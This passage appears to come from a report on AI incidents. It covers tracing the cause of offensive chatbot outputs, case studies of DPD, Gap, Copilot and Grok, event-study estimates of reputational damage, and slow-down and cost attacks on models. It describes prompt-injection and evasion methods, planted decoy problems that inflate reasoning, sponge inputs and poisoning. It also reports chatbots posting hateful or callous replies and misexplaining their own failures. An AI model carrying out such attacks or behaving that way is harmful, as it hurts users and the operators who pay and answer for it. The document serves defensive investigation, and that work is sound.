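The audience is also harder to estimate than a website's, where the owner can count visits. Only one person sees a rude reply in a private support chat until that person posts it. Bots that reply in public start with a larger audience, but many people still see only a screenshot, without the earlier messages. The people who judge the owner may therefore know less about what caused the reply than its first reader did.

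### Finding the route behind an offensive output

An offensive output can come from echoed input, corrupted training data, prompt injection, a changed system prompt or an ordinary model error. Because the output may be identical in every case, an investigator has to find the cause by examining what went into the model, then changing one thing at a time to see whether the output changes.

1. Save the evidence before anyone tidies up. This means the exact output and its time, the whole conversation above it, the user's profile if the model can read it, any pages or posts the model retrieved, and the versions of the model and system prompt then in use. A screenshot isn't enough.
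2. Find out how many people got similar outputs. If users with unrelated questions all start getting the same theme at a definite moment, something they share has changed, most likely the system prompt or the code that assembles it. Compare the prompt with the last approved version, restore that version, and check whether the outputs stop. The change log should show who made the edit.
3. If the trouble is confined to a few conversations, search for the offensive words in whatever the user supplied. A near-verbatim match points to an echo. Make the same request with a harmless sentence in place of the offensive one, and if the bot repeats that too, the echo is confirmed.
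4. Look through the chat and any retrieved pages for text that gives the model orders, such as telling it to ignore its rules or play a character. That points to prompt injection. Take the text out and run the conversation again.
5. Ask the bare question in a fresh conversation, with the approved prompt and nothing retrieved. If the offensive answer persists, the cause is probably in the model itself. Put the same question to a version trained before the suspect data came in. If the older version gives clean answers and the newer data contain the phrase, the likely cause is corrupted training data, and the records should show who supplied it.
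6. If every version gives the offensive answer and there is no sign that anyone planted anything, treat it as an ordinary model error. This conclusion is only as good as the checks before it.

Retrieved pages can mislead a model without giving it instructions. OECD's *AI Chatbots Manipulated to Spread Misinformation via Simple Online Tricks* (2026) describes researchers who put false content online and got ChatGPT and Google's chatbots to repeat it, on subjects including health and finance. As with an injection, removing the page from the model's input shows whether the page caused the output, but the fix is to choose sources more carefully.

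It's hard for an outsider to be sure that an offensive output is an ordinary error rather than the result of an attack. Tangermann and Christian (2026), in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups*, reported overtly racist answers from the AI summaries in Google's search results. These could have appeared without an attack, since the web has plenty of racist text for a model to summarise. But only someone who could see which pages the model had read could rule out a planted page.

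Chance complicates the reruns. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a clean rerun proves little. Suppose a model gives an offensive answer to a certain question one time in 50. The chance that 20 reruns all come out clean is

0.98^20 = 0.67

so the investigator would miss the fault two times out of three. It takes about 150 reruns to bring the chance of missing it below 5%.

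Asking a chatbot to explain its own failure is mostly useless. When X briefly suspended Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, in August 2025, Grok gave three conflicting explanations (Gizmodo, 2025). A model produces a plausible account of its own failure the same way it produces any other text. It can sometimes reproduce part of its system prompt, which is more useful because the operator can check it against the original.

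### Vulgar translations from gibberish

Some offensive outputs come from an evasion attack, in which the input contains neither the offensive words nor any readable instruction. Wallace, Stern and Song demonstrated this on commercial translation services in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (2020).

Wallace and colleagues couldn't see inside the translation services of Google, Bing and Systran, so they first copied them by training their own models on the services' translations. The copies came within 0.6 points of the originals on BLEU, a standard 100-point measure of how closely a translation matches a human one. The researchers then searched for bad inputs on a copy, using its internal numbers to decide which words to change. To get vulgar output, they started with an offensive sentence and swapped its words for nonsense while keeping the translation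 the same. Some of the resulting gibberish also made the real services produce vulgar text.

These attackers were researchers, and the harm was negligible because a person who types gibberish into a translation page is normally the only one who sees the result. The attack would matter more on a site that automatically translates users' posts. An investigator following the steps above would find that a meaningless input produced a fluent insult, and probably that small changes to the input made the insult disappear.

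### Customer-service bots

In January 2024 the parcel company DPD switched off the AI in its customer-service chatbot after a frustrated customer got the chatbot to swear, criticise the service and write poems about how bad the company was. Blaze Media's *'F\*\*k yeah! I'll do my best'* reports that this took little prompting. DPD told the press that an error had occurred after a system update.

The customer got the bot to break its operator's rules by typing requests straight into the chat, which is the simplest kind of prompt injection. If DPD was right about the update, its own change had made this easier. By the test of intent, the customer was an attacker, because he wanted the bot to misbehave. The word sounds absurd for a man who had lost patience with a parcel service, and a record of the case should include what he was after. But DPD would have needed the same repair if the attacker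 had been a rival.

Clothing retailer Gap had a similar problem when users got its new chatbot to talk about sex toys. According to EMARKETER's *Gap's AI chatbot slip-up spotlights rising brand safety concerns*, Sierra, which supplied the bot, blamed a "bad actor" who had tried to get round the restrictions on more than a dozen of its clients' bots. Sierra said its detection system had stopped every attempt except the one on Gap, whose safeguards were "inadvertently misconfigured". By this account, the attack on Gap would have failed without the misconfiguration.

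Owners have an obvious reason to prefer explanations that involve an attacker. In February 2024 Microsoft investigated disturbing replies from its assistant Copilot, which had told a user claiming to have post-traumatic stress disorder that it didn't care whether they lived or died. Fortune (2024) reports that Microsoft concluded users had deliberately tried to fool Copilot into such replies. That may well be true, but outsiders would need the full conversations to tell whether a user was distressed or trying to trick Copilot.

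### Grok in May and July 2025

Grok has an account on the social network X, where it answers users in public. On 14 May 2025 it began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to people who had asked about other things.

xAI's statement, quoted in Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, says that someone made "an unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt on X at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. In Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), the company adds that the change had bypassed its review process. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, tighten its reviews and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

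The visible behavior fits that explanation well. Unrelated questions produced answers on the same theme, and the problem started at a definite point and stopped within hours. Grok had also generated a reply to a user stating that its creators had instructed it to address the subject, according to an agency report on SpaceDaily. This case is the closest of them all to a defaced website, because someone changed a stored text that affected every conversation.

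It is harder to say whether there was an attacker. Someone acted deliberately and without permission, but xAI didn't say who or why. In an earlier case, in February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change without asking anyone, thinking it would help (Fortune, 2025). That was an employee's misjudgement, not an attack. Because the intent behind the May change is unknown, it should be recorded only as an insider's unauthorised change.

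In July, Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk said it had been "too compliant to user prompts", which put much of the blame on users. In a later statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI blamed an update to the code that feeds Grok, made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and live for 16 hours. xAI said outdated code had made Grok susceptible to users' existing posts, including extremist ones, and that the underlying language model was not involved.

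KEYT lists some of the instructions that xAI held responsible. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and another told it to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering. Together they explain how the bot could produce Nazi material without a direct request, since hateful posts would prompt hateful replies. The changed prompt worked by making Grok do something close to echoing those posts, so an investigator who stopped at the prompt change would have missed part of the cause.

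xAI's account may not be complete. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points out that over the 4 July weekend xAI had already published an instruction telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Timestamps could help to separate the two causes, because the update can't explain any offensive reply from before 11 p.m. on 7 July.

According to xAI, no attacker was behind the July update. Some users baited the bot once they saw what it would do, and their conversations were attacks on a system that xAI had already broken. However, Engadget notes that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting.

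Restoring the prompt didn't fully solve the problem. The newer Grok 4 sometimes gave its surname as "Hitler", apparently because it searched the web and found jokes about the July posts. Unlike a defaced website, a chatbot that can search the web may be affected by coverage of its own defacement. Willison (2025) tracked the repair in xAI's published prompts, where xAI added an instruction not to trust outside sources about the model's identity.

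### Grok's user profiles in August 2026

The best-documented case of 2026 nearly repeats Tay. In August, X users got Grok to post a baseless accusation that Musk viewed child sexual abuse material, together with a call for his assassination. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) explains that Grok was repeating inflammatory text from users' profiles.

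The explanation in that headline came from Grok, so it deserves little weight, and "prompt injection" may be the wrong term. A profile could have contained hidden instructions to the model, but the users may simply have asked Grok to repeat text that they had written there. Replacing the profile text with a harmless sentence and asking again would show which happened. If Grok was only repeating the text, the remedy would be to filter what it repeats in public or to stop it from reading out profiles, and retraining the model would be wasted effort.

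There were clearly attackers here, and their method was easier to hide than the one used against Tay. A "repeat after me" request stays in the thread for anyone to find, but a user can change a profile as soon as the bot has replied, so investigators need a copy of the profile as it stood at the time. The weakness was already known in December 2024, when Willison reported a security researcher's finding in *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*. Grok's system prompt began with the user's name, handle and location, which put text of the user's choosing among the operator's instructions. The researcher had reported this and other problems to xAI, which closed them all as "Informational".

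It is still unclear whether another Grok case from 2026 was an attack. OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026), an automated summary from March, says only that the posts came in response to user prompts. Those prompts could have asked for a racist joke, dictated one or posed an innocent question, and a user who asked an innocent question wasn't an attacker.

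## Estimating reputational damage

Reputational damage is a consequence of some other impact, never a technical effect. When Grok praised Hitler in July 2025, the posts could harm xAI's reputation only once people had seen them and blamed the company. Almost any impact can lead to reputational damage, including an offensive reply, an outage, a leak of customer data or a fraud check that fails to detect a thief.

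An analyst can use server logs to find out which reply a chatbot gave and when, but not how many people now avoid the company. She has to look for evidence of that outside the system, then work out how much of any loss of customers would have happened anyway.

### What an analyst can measure

Companies seldom disclose much that would help to estimate reputational damage. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, matched 1,901 AI incidents to the filings in which companies must disclose their material risks to the SEC, the US markets regulator. The companies themselves reported only 33 of the incidents, or 1.7%. Alfi and Cone (2026), in *Mapping the unknown*, conclude that nobody knows the full cost of AI incidents because nobody tracks it consistently. Estimates of reputational damage therefore have to rely on indirect measures.

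The share price is the quickest of these measures and puts the damage in money, but it exists only for companies with traded shares. Of the 9,001 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues collected, 6,771 involved no company registered with the SEC. OpenAI accounted for more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. The share price may also miss damage to a large company. The harm from one bad search engine answer, for example, is tiny compared with Alphabet's revenue and may not move its shares.

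Customer loss is closer to what most people mean by a damaged reputation. Suppose that 2.0% of a bank's customers normally leave each month, but 2.6% leave in the month after its chatbot insults someone. If departures from similar banks rose from 2.0% to 2.2% in the same month, the incident accounts for about 0.4 percentage points, or 2,000 people at a bank with 500,000 customers. Lending, Minnick and Schorno (2018), cited by Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues in *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, found significant falls in deposits at banks after data breaches and large falls in sales at other breached firms.

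Surveys measure opinion directly, but people who say they distrust a company may keep using it. Surveys also need a baseline to show a change, and few companies will have asked the right question shortly before an attack.

Regulatory attention is the easiest sign of reputational damage to count, in investigations, fines and recalls. After users noticed in 2019 that the Apple credit card offered women lower limits than men, New York's financial regulator announced an investigation. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) gives a sensible way to record such responses. It traces each incident from the failure, through immediate restrictions and longer-term changes, to legal and financial consequences, and marks a step "not reported" when the sources mention no action. A missing report doesn't prove that nobody paid a fine. The number of regulatory actions is still a loose measure of reputation,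 since a regulator may act because a company broke the law, whatever the public thinks of the company.

### The event study

An event study estimates how much of a share price movement came from a particular piece of news. Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen (2026), in *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions*, describe the usual procedure. The analyst takes a period before the event and uses regression, a method for fitting a line to data, to find how the stock normally moves with the market. She then uses that line to predict the stock's return on the day of the news. The difference between the actual and predicted returns is the abnormal return:

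abnormal return = stock's return − (alpha + beta × market's return)

Alpha is the stock's usual daily return when the market is flat. Beta is how far the stock tends to move when the market moves by 1%.

Take an invented company worth $50 billion, with an alpha of 0 and a beta of 1.2. On the day that newspapers report an attack on its chatbot, the market falls 0.5% and the stock falls 3.0%. The predicted return is

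0 + 1.2 × (−0.5%) = −0.6%

and the abnormal return is

−3.0% − (−0.6%) = −2.4%

which comes to $1.2 billion. The shares actually lost $1.5 billion, but the other $300 million went with the market. If the news broke late in the day or took time to spread, the analyst can add up the abnormal returns over several days, often three. The total is the cumulative abnormal return.

The $1.2 billion reflects everything investors expect to follow from the attack, including fines, repairs and lawsuits as well as lost customers. If they expect $400 million in fines and repairs, reputational damage accounts for at most $800 million. Outsiders rarely know how investors split the total.

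### What can spoil the estimate

Share prices move every day for no obvious reason. Suppose the invented company's return typically misses its prediction by 1.5 percentage points (one standard deviation). If the misses follow a bell curve, a miss of at least 2.4 points in either direction happens by chance on about one day in nine. So the $1.2 billion could easily be noise. Averaging over 25 similar incidents would cut the typical error to 0.3 points, but only if the errors are independent.

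The formula removes only the market's movement, so if the company published other news on the day the attack was reported, such as poor quarterly results, the abnormal return includes the effects of both. Intraday prices sometimes help separate them if the two pieces of news came out hours apart. Otherwise, it is safest to drop the case.

A later recovery can make the first day's figure misleading. Measuring over a longer period can account for this, but it also increases the noise. Over 20 trading days, a typical daily error of 1.5 points becomes about 6.7 points, much larger than a loss of 2.4 points. Studies of data breaches disagree on how long the damage lasts. According to Maréchal and colleagues, Tosun (2021) found a significant effect only on the day after the announcement. Lending, Minnick and Schorno found a 3.5% loss over a year.

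The incident can move the benchmark. Many analysts use an industry index alongside the market, and that index includes competitors. When Intel announced manufacturing delays in July 2020, the shares of its rival AMD rose, so an index containing AMD would have made Intel's expected return too high and its abnormal loss too large. Suppose the invented company's analyst uses an industry index instead of the market, with the same beta, and a rival's gain lifts the index from −0.5% to −0.3%. The estimated damage rises from $1.2 billion to $1.32 billion, even though the company's own return is the same.

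AI incidents may often make the estimate too low instead. Wang and Laufer (2025), in *Managing Spillover Crises in the Age of Generative AI*, warn that a crisis at one organisation can harm the reputations of others in its sector. If investors mark down every company with a chatbot, the index falls too, so the affected company's loss looks smaller by comparison. Johannesson and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation without the affected competitors, or with the market alone, to see how much the estimate changes.

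Small samples can produce large errors in estimates of reputational damage. Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024), in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, report an average cumulative abnormal return of −21.04% after AI incidents, based on five US firms. With so few firms, one extreme loss can produce an average that large. If four firms lose 5% each and the fifth loses 85%, the average loss is 21%, even though no firm's loss is close to that. The figure shouldn't be used to estimate another firm's loss.

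### Share prices after cyber incidents and AI failures

The best share price evidence on attacks comes from ordinary cybersecurity. Maréchal and colleagues used newswire headlines to find cyber incidents at listed companies from 2012 to 2022, and estimated an average abnormal return of −0.89%. The average was not statistically significant once they corrected for two problems that made it appear highly significant in conventional tests. Companies that suffer cyber incidents tend to resemble one another, so their shares move together, and returns become more volatile around an incident.

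Data breaches were an exception, with an average loss of 1.3%, or $1.9 billion. Health companies lost 5.2% on average. There was no evidence that ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, significantly affected a company's value. Most likely, investors react to some kinds of attack and largely ignore others, so an analyst should avoid applying one average to all of them. An attack that makes a chatbot reveal customer records is probably more like these breaches than an attack that makes it swear.

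*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024), the broadest event study of AI failures, examined 120 failures of AI services at listed companies. The failures reduced the companies' value. Small firms lost more than large ones, and recent failures did more damage than older ones. Failures of accuracy cost the most, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness. Privacy's third place is slightly at odds with the finding that data breaches are the worst kind of cyber incident, although a privacy failure by an AI service needn't involve a breach.

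A small reaction can also mean that investors already expected trouble. Allmendinger and colleagues cite Jiang and colleagues (2026), who found that share prices react less to an AI incident when the company had disclosed that kind of risk. The shares may have lost some value earlier, when investors first took the risk seriously, and an event study of the incident wouldn't detect that loss.

Allmendinger and colleagues studied disclosures rather than costs, and they suggest that future research link their incidents to fines, lawsuits and stock returns. For now, Song and colleagues' ranking is a reasonable guide to which failures are worse, but a weak basis for estimating the damage in dollars.

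### Trust and blame after AI failures

Unlike share prices, experiments can isolate the public's reaction, because the researcher controls what people read. *When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, 2021) reports eight studies on whether people judge a brand more harshly after an algorithm's mistake or a person's. In a preliminary study, 403 adults read about an investment firm. When nothing had gone wrong, they rated the firm about equally whether it used algorithms or employees. When a mistake had lost customers money, the firm's average rating was 4.55 if an algorithm had made the mistake and 3.63 if a manager had.

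In another study, this leniency also affected how much money people gave. The 157 participants read about an electronics retailer whose charity campaign had called Covid-19 the "Chinese Virus". They could then give part of their $1.50 payment to the charity through the retailer. Those who read that an algorithm had designed the advertisement gave 21 cents on average, compared with 8 cents among those who read that managers had designed it.

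Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi attribute the difference to how people see algorithms. Participants saw an algorithm as less able than a person to intend and to act, so they held it less responsible and were somewhat more lenient toward the brand as a result. If this explanation is right, making an algorithm seem more like a person should remove the advantage, and in two further studies it did. The table gives average attitudes to the brand, where a higher number is better.

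| Scenario | Participants | Ordinary algorithm | Employees | More humanlike algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiat Chrysler recalls cars over faulty cruise control | 251 | 4.59 | 4.17 | Not tested |
| Investment firm loses customers' money | 372 | 4.25 | 3.63 | 3.74 (named "Charles") |
| Twitter shows users offensive tweets | 310 | 4.76 | 4.20 | 4.21 (described as machine learning) |

People were also harsher when the algorithm's task called for subjective judgement, such as rating a university applicant's personality, and when it interacted with customers. A chatbot with a name learns from data, holds conversations and often makes subjective judgements, so its owner should expect little or no leniency. In Brooks's *Sorry, Siri*, Srinivasan gives Tay as an example of the risk a company takes when it gives a program a name and a personality.

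The experiments measure a first reaction to a short and often fictional story. They can't show whether people would still care a month later, or whether anyone would close an account. They are better evidence for comparing how much anger different failures provoke than for estimating how much a company will lose.

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) found in 13 studies with 3,724 participants that people generalise more broadly from an algorithm's failure than from a person's. When people learn that one government algorithm has made a mistake, they expect less of other algorithms, because they think of AI systems as much alike. This is compatible with Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi's results, since people may blame the company less for an algorithm's mistake and still trust algorithms in general less afterwards. Some of the reputational damage would then fall on companies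 that did nothing wrong.

Reputational damage may also depend on how easy the failed task looks. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes the abstract of a study in which people inferred too much from AI failures on tasks that humans find easy. An attack that makes a model fail at something a child could do may therefore reduce trust in the model more than a subtle error with worse consequences.

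*When Algorithms Go Bad* (2021), Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi's summary of their research, recommends that companies publicise when technology supervises an algorithm, because consumers then react less negatively to its mistakes. Srinivasan adds in *Sorry, Siri* that it may be wiser not to publicise human supervision. This advice is about limiting blame and gives no reason to think that human reviewers catch fewer errors.

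### When an outsider caused the failure

A company would like the public to see it as the victim of an attack, and research on crises suggests that it might. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi cite earlier findings that consumers become angry and seek revenge when they believe a firm was responsible for harm and could have prevented it. In situational crisis communication theory, the communication scholar W. Timothy Coombs similarly groups product tampering by outsiders with natural disasters and false rumours, as crises for which people hold an organisation least responsible.

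Reputational damage is hard to estimate because an outsider can cause a failure that the company could have prevented. A shop that is burgled while its alarm is off is still a victim, but its customers may wonder why the alarm was off. After an attack on a chatbot, customers may likewise wonder why the owner didn't prevent it, particularly if a researcher had warned the owner about the weakness.

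A company can lose reputation even when the cause is an outside attack. According to a summary by Maréchal and colleagues, Kamiya and colleagues (2021) found signs of this in lower credit ratings or slower sales growth at firms targeted by cyberattacks. But these results don't show whether the firms would have suffered more if the fault had been entirely their own.

Companies seem to suffer little when outsiders misuse their systems against third parties, for example by running deepfake scam advertisements on Facebook. Allmendinger and colleagues found that in 42% of incidents of fraud, scams and manipulation, the company did not disclose that type of risk before or after the incident. They suggest that the harm falls on the victims and rarely on the company, partly because US law largely shields platforms from liability for what others post. This is evidence about companies' legal exposure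 more than about whether people blame them, and the scammers were mostly using the company's system to deceive other people, not attacking it.

An article in Harvard Business Review (2025) suggests that the company would get less sympathy. It reports that people tend to blame the AI first when something goes wrong, and that they blame a company more if it has overstated what its AI can do. One of its examples is the robotaxi company Cruise. In October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which then hit and dragged her. Cruise later recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles. The case is a poor test of whether people blame the AI first, though, because the robotaxi also did serious harm.

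None of this work provides direct evidence on attacks against AI systems. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, like Longoni and colleagues, compare an algorithm's failure with a person's, not an attacked algorithm with a faulty one. Song and colleagues compare AI failures by industry, firm size, year and type, but none of these categories separates attacks from accidents. An inexpensive experiment could test the difference. Three groups would read the same abusive chatbot reply. One would be told that a hacker had planted the instruction that caused it, another that the company had botched an update, and the third that a hacker had used a weakness the company already knew about. Without such a result, an analyst has no good basis for lowering an estimate of reputational damage just because there was an attacker.

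## Denial of service and inflated costs

Outages and inflated bills are easier to measure than reputational damage because they appear in the operator's own records. Those records don't always show who caused the problem or how. An attacker can stop a machine learning service, or make it very expensive to run, using four methods that leave different patterns in monitoring data.

| Method | What rises | What stays normal |
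|---|---|---|
| Flood of ordinary requests | Number of requests | Time and tokens per request |
| A few expensive requests | Time, tokens or tool calls per request | Number of requests |
| False alarms | Alerts, blocked messages, complaints from legitimate users | Load on the servers |
| Stolen access or computing power | Spending on one account or machine, often at odd hours | The public service |

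A token is a word or piece of a word that a language model reads or writes as one unit, and model providers usually charge by the token.

The same attack can cause either an outage or a higher bill, depending on how the operator buys capacity. If the number of servers is fixed, requests queue and users wait. If a cloud service adds machines automatically, users may notice nothing, but the operator pays for the extra machines. A company that sells flat-fee subscriptions pays for the extra computation itself, as Liu, Wang and colleagues point out in *ReasoningBomb* (2026). The developer of an app built on another company's model pays that company for every extra token.

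### Floods of ordinary requests

An attacker needs no knowledge of machine learning to flood a system with more requests than it can answer. MITRE notes that AI services are often easy to overload because they depend on expensive, specialised hardware.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek restricted new registrations, saying its services were under large-scale malicious attack. Its app had just reached the top of Apple's US download chart, so many genuine users were arriving at the same time. Outsiders couldn't tell how much of the trouble came from the attacks and how much from the new users. An operator is more likely to be able to tell, because it can check whether the extra requests come from accounts created in the same hour or repeat nearly identical prompts.

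The usual defence is a rate limit. MITRE recommends combining short-term limits with longer-term quotas for each user, access key or device. Attackers can get round these limits by spreading their requests over many accounts or using stolen credentials. A tight limit also hurts legitimate users who share an account or key, such as 30 pupils at a school who open the same tool at the same time.

### Why some requests need more computation

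Rate limits do little against an attacker who sends only a few requests that each require a lot of computation. Such requests are possible because two inputs of the same length may require very different amounts of computation. In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) called the difference between average and worst-case performance the energy gap and built inputs to exploit it.

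Part of the gap comes from how a language model divides text into tokens. Its vocabulary is a fixed set of common words and word pieces, so it splits unfamiliar words into more tokens than familiar ones. In an example from Shumailov and colleagues, "athazagoraphobia" becomes four tokens, and mistyping one letter raises that to seven without making the word longer.

The length of the output matters more. A translation model generates one token at a time and stops only when it produces an end-of-sentence marker. It computes each token from the input and the tokens it has already generated, so later tokens take more computation than earlier ones. An input that delays the end marker can therefore make a short request take a very long time to process.

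Many of the numbers inside a neural network are zero for a typical input, and some chips save time and energy by skipping multiplications by zero. An input that produces fewer zeros reduces that saving.

Shumailov and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to find inputs that take a model unusually large amounts of energy or time to process. The algorithm repeatedly keeps the most demanding candidates from a pool, combines them and makes random changes. An attacker who can time the model's responses can use this method without access to its internals. The results depended heavily on the task. On a test of whether sentences are grammatical, 50-character inputs roughly doubled the energy used and took 27% longer. On English-to-German translation, 15-character inputs took about 24 to 26 times as long as normal text. The effect on image models was weaker.

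Shumailov and colleagues tested Microsoft's Azure translation service, which took about 1 millisecond to translate normal text but 6 seconds for the worst 50-character input, or 6,000 times as long. Some of the translations ran to thousands of characters. The researchers sent one request at a time and warned Microsoft, so their test doesn't show whether other customers would have had to wait.

The attack also became much weaker when the attacker couldn't test inputs on the target. On a graphics processor, inputs built for one translation model slowed other models by a factor of about 1.6 to 3.3, compared with 43 for the original model. Early detection is therefore useful, because an attacker who has to search for inputs that slow the target may send a very large number of queries first. The Azure experiments took about 200,000.

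Later researchers moved the attack into training. In *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022) altered a few of a model's training updates so that it used more energy and time on every input. A company that outsources its training could be exposed. Monitoring would show all requests slowing down after a new version went live, but no individual request would look suspicious. Going back to the old version should fix the problem, but Cinà and colleagues found that cleaning the poisoned model might be too expensive for most users. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) describes another method, SkipSponge, which changes a trained model's parameters directly, without retraining.

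### How a few slow requests block a queue

A small number of expensive requests can stop a server that seems to have plenty of spare capacity. Suppose a server needs 0.1 seconds for each request and receives 6 a second. Each second brings 0.6 seconds of work, so the server is busy 60% of the time. If 5% of those requests start taking 20 times as long, or 2 seconds each, the mean service time becomes

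0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.195 seconds

and the utilisation, which is the amount of work arriving as a share of what the server can do, becomes

6 × 0.195 = 1.17, or 117%

The server now falls behind by 0.17 seconds of work every second. After ten minutes a new request waits about 102 seconds, and the queue keeps growing until the attacker stops, users give up or the server refuses requests. The request rate hasn't changed, so an operator who watches only that rate would see nothing wrong.

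Users notice the attack well before utilisation reaches 100%. If requests arrive at random and the server takes them in order, the average wait before the server starts on a request is

arrivals per second × mean squared service time / (2 × (1 − utilisation))

Before the attack, the average wait is 0.075 seconds. If only 2% of requests are expensive, it rises to about 1.6 seconds, 21 times as long, even though utilisation is 83%, which looks safe. The wait rises this much because the formula squares the service time, which gives the rare slow requests most of the weight.

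The attacker may instead send requests on top of the legitimate ones. One 2-second request every five seconds fills the server's spare 40%. The attacker would need to send four ordinary requests a second to do the same. A limit of 30 requests a minute per user would stop one account from sending 240 ordinary requests a minute, but not from sending 12 of the 2-second ones.

A limit on the time spent on each request works better. If the server abandons any request after 0.5 seconds, the original 5% of slow requests raise utilisation to only 72%, and the average wait is about 0.24 seconds. But legitimate requests that need more than half a second also fail.

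### Slow-down attacks on reasoning models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they decide how many steps to write. Liu and colleagues approximate the cost of a request as

cost per token × (prompt tokens + reasoning tokens + answer tokens)

Reasoning tokens often make up most of this total, so an attacker who can trigger long reasoning does not need strange text or a long answer.

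In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) made a model do extra work by adding a decoy problem to a web page or document that it read while helping a user. The added text included instructions that gave the model a reason to solve the decoy, which it did before answering the user's real question. This is indirect prompt injection, but unusually, the attacker wants the answer to stay correct so that nobody investigates.

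On one set of factual questions, an attack raised the average number of reasoning tokens used by OpenAI's o1 from 160 to 7,440, a 46-fold increase, though the model still answered every question correctly. On another set, the average rose from 570 to 7,150, a 13-fold increase. The attack added about 7,000 tokens in both cases, so the number of added tokens is a better basis for estimating losses than the multiple.

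One poisoned answer costs little. GPT-5 used about 3,050 extra tokens per question in the second set, which comes to 3 cents at the $10 per million tokens quoted by Kumar and colleagues. If the app answered 100,000 questions from the poisoned page, it would lose about $3,000. The attack is therefore a serious financial threat mainly when many users' questions lead to the same page, or when the model is expensive. In later tests, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, used about 3,900 tokens per attacked question, which comes to nearly 20 cents at $50 per million.

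Newer models haven't become resistant to the attack. Kumar and colleagues conclude that they are becoming more vulnerable, but the paper's figures show no steady trend. On the same questions under attack, o1 used 7,150 tokens, the later o3-mini used 2,180, and GPT-5, the newest of the three, used 3,610.

An attacker can also directly send questions that are expensive to answer. Liu and colleagues trained a model to write short puzzles that provoke long reasoning. In the version with the shortest prompts, puzzles averaging 60 tokens produced an average of 17,096 tokens across ten models, compared with 1,158 for simple factual questions. Individual models averaged from about 3,000 tokens (Kimi K2) to more than 32,000 (NVIDIA's Nemotron 3). An attacker who pays by the token gains little from this, because he pays for the long output himself. The attack makes more sense against a free service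 or a flat-fee subscription.

The puzzles seem to work much less well when they are placed inside someone else's request. Kumar and colleagues tested the method on o1 for comparison with their own and found that it barely increased reasoning. This isn't necessarily a contradiction, since a model has to deal with a puzzle the user asks it to solve but can ignore one in its source material.

Liu and colleagues also simulated the effect on a server that handled requests in order, where the legitimate requests were easy factual questions. The table shows the results when 10% of requests were hostile, under different caps on response length.

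| Cap on response, in tokens | Computing time taken by attacker | Fall in honest requests served |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 27.4% | 28.5% |
| 8,000 | 43.0% | 34.1% |
| 16,000 | 57.2% | 44.7% |
| 32,000 | 64.3% | 49.8% |

With the highest cap, hostile requests took 20.7% of computing time when they made up 1% of traffic, and 48.3% when they made up 5%. Each hostile request therefore took about 16 to 26 times as long as a legitimate one, so the factor of 20 in the queueing example is realistic for this kind of traffic.

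The factor would be much smaller if the honest users asked harder questions. The same ten models used an average of 11,926 tokens on each problem from AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, and less than twice as many on each hostile puzzle. A service for mathematicians would therefore lose a smaller share of its capacity than the simulation suggests, but attackers would also be harder to tell from customers.

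A limit of 4,000 tokens reduces the damage a good deal, but the same comparison shows that it would cut off a typical AIME solution about a third of the way through. Operators can reduce this problem by giving higher limits to established or paying customers, though new customers then get a worse service.

More selective defences exist for attacks through web pages and documents. Three commercial or open-source prompt-injection filters failed to flag the decoys that Kumar and colleagues planted. Asking another model to remove irrelevant text roughly halved the accuracy of the answers when the decoy was closely woven into the page, because that model also removed useful information. Rewording the page before the model read it removed most or all of the extra reasoning, but also lowered accuracy. A more promising suggestion is to set the reasoning budget from the user's question alone, before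 the model sees any outside text. A simple question would then get a small budget whatever the page contains, though some simple questions have complicated answers.

A model can reason at length without being attacked. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) cites research in which reasoning models repeated the same reasoning because a question left out a necessary premise. An operator can look for an attack by grouping costs by the pages and documents the model retrieved. If unrelated questions become expensive whenever the model reads one page, that page is probably the cause.

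### Agents that run up a bill

An AI agent answers a request in many steps, which gives an attacker more ways to raise the cost. The agent may call the model again after every tool call, and each time the model processes the accumulated results. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) lists two ways to exploit this: planting redundant material that stays in the agent's context, and making a tool return an oversized result.

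Suppose a tool returns 10,000 tokens of junk on the first of 30 steps. If nothing removes the junk, the model reads it on each of the 29 remaining steps, for a total of 290,000 tokens, though no single step looks unusual. The bill may not rise in proportion, because many providers charge less for text that the model has read recently.

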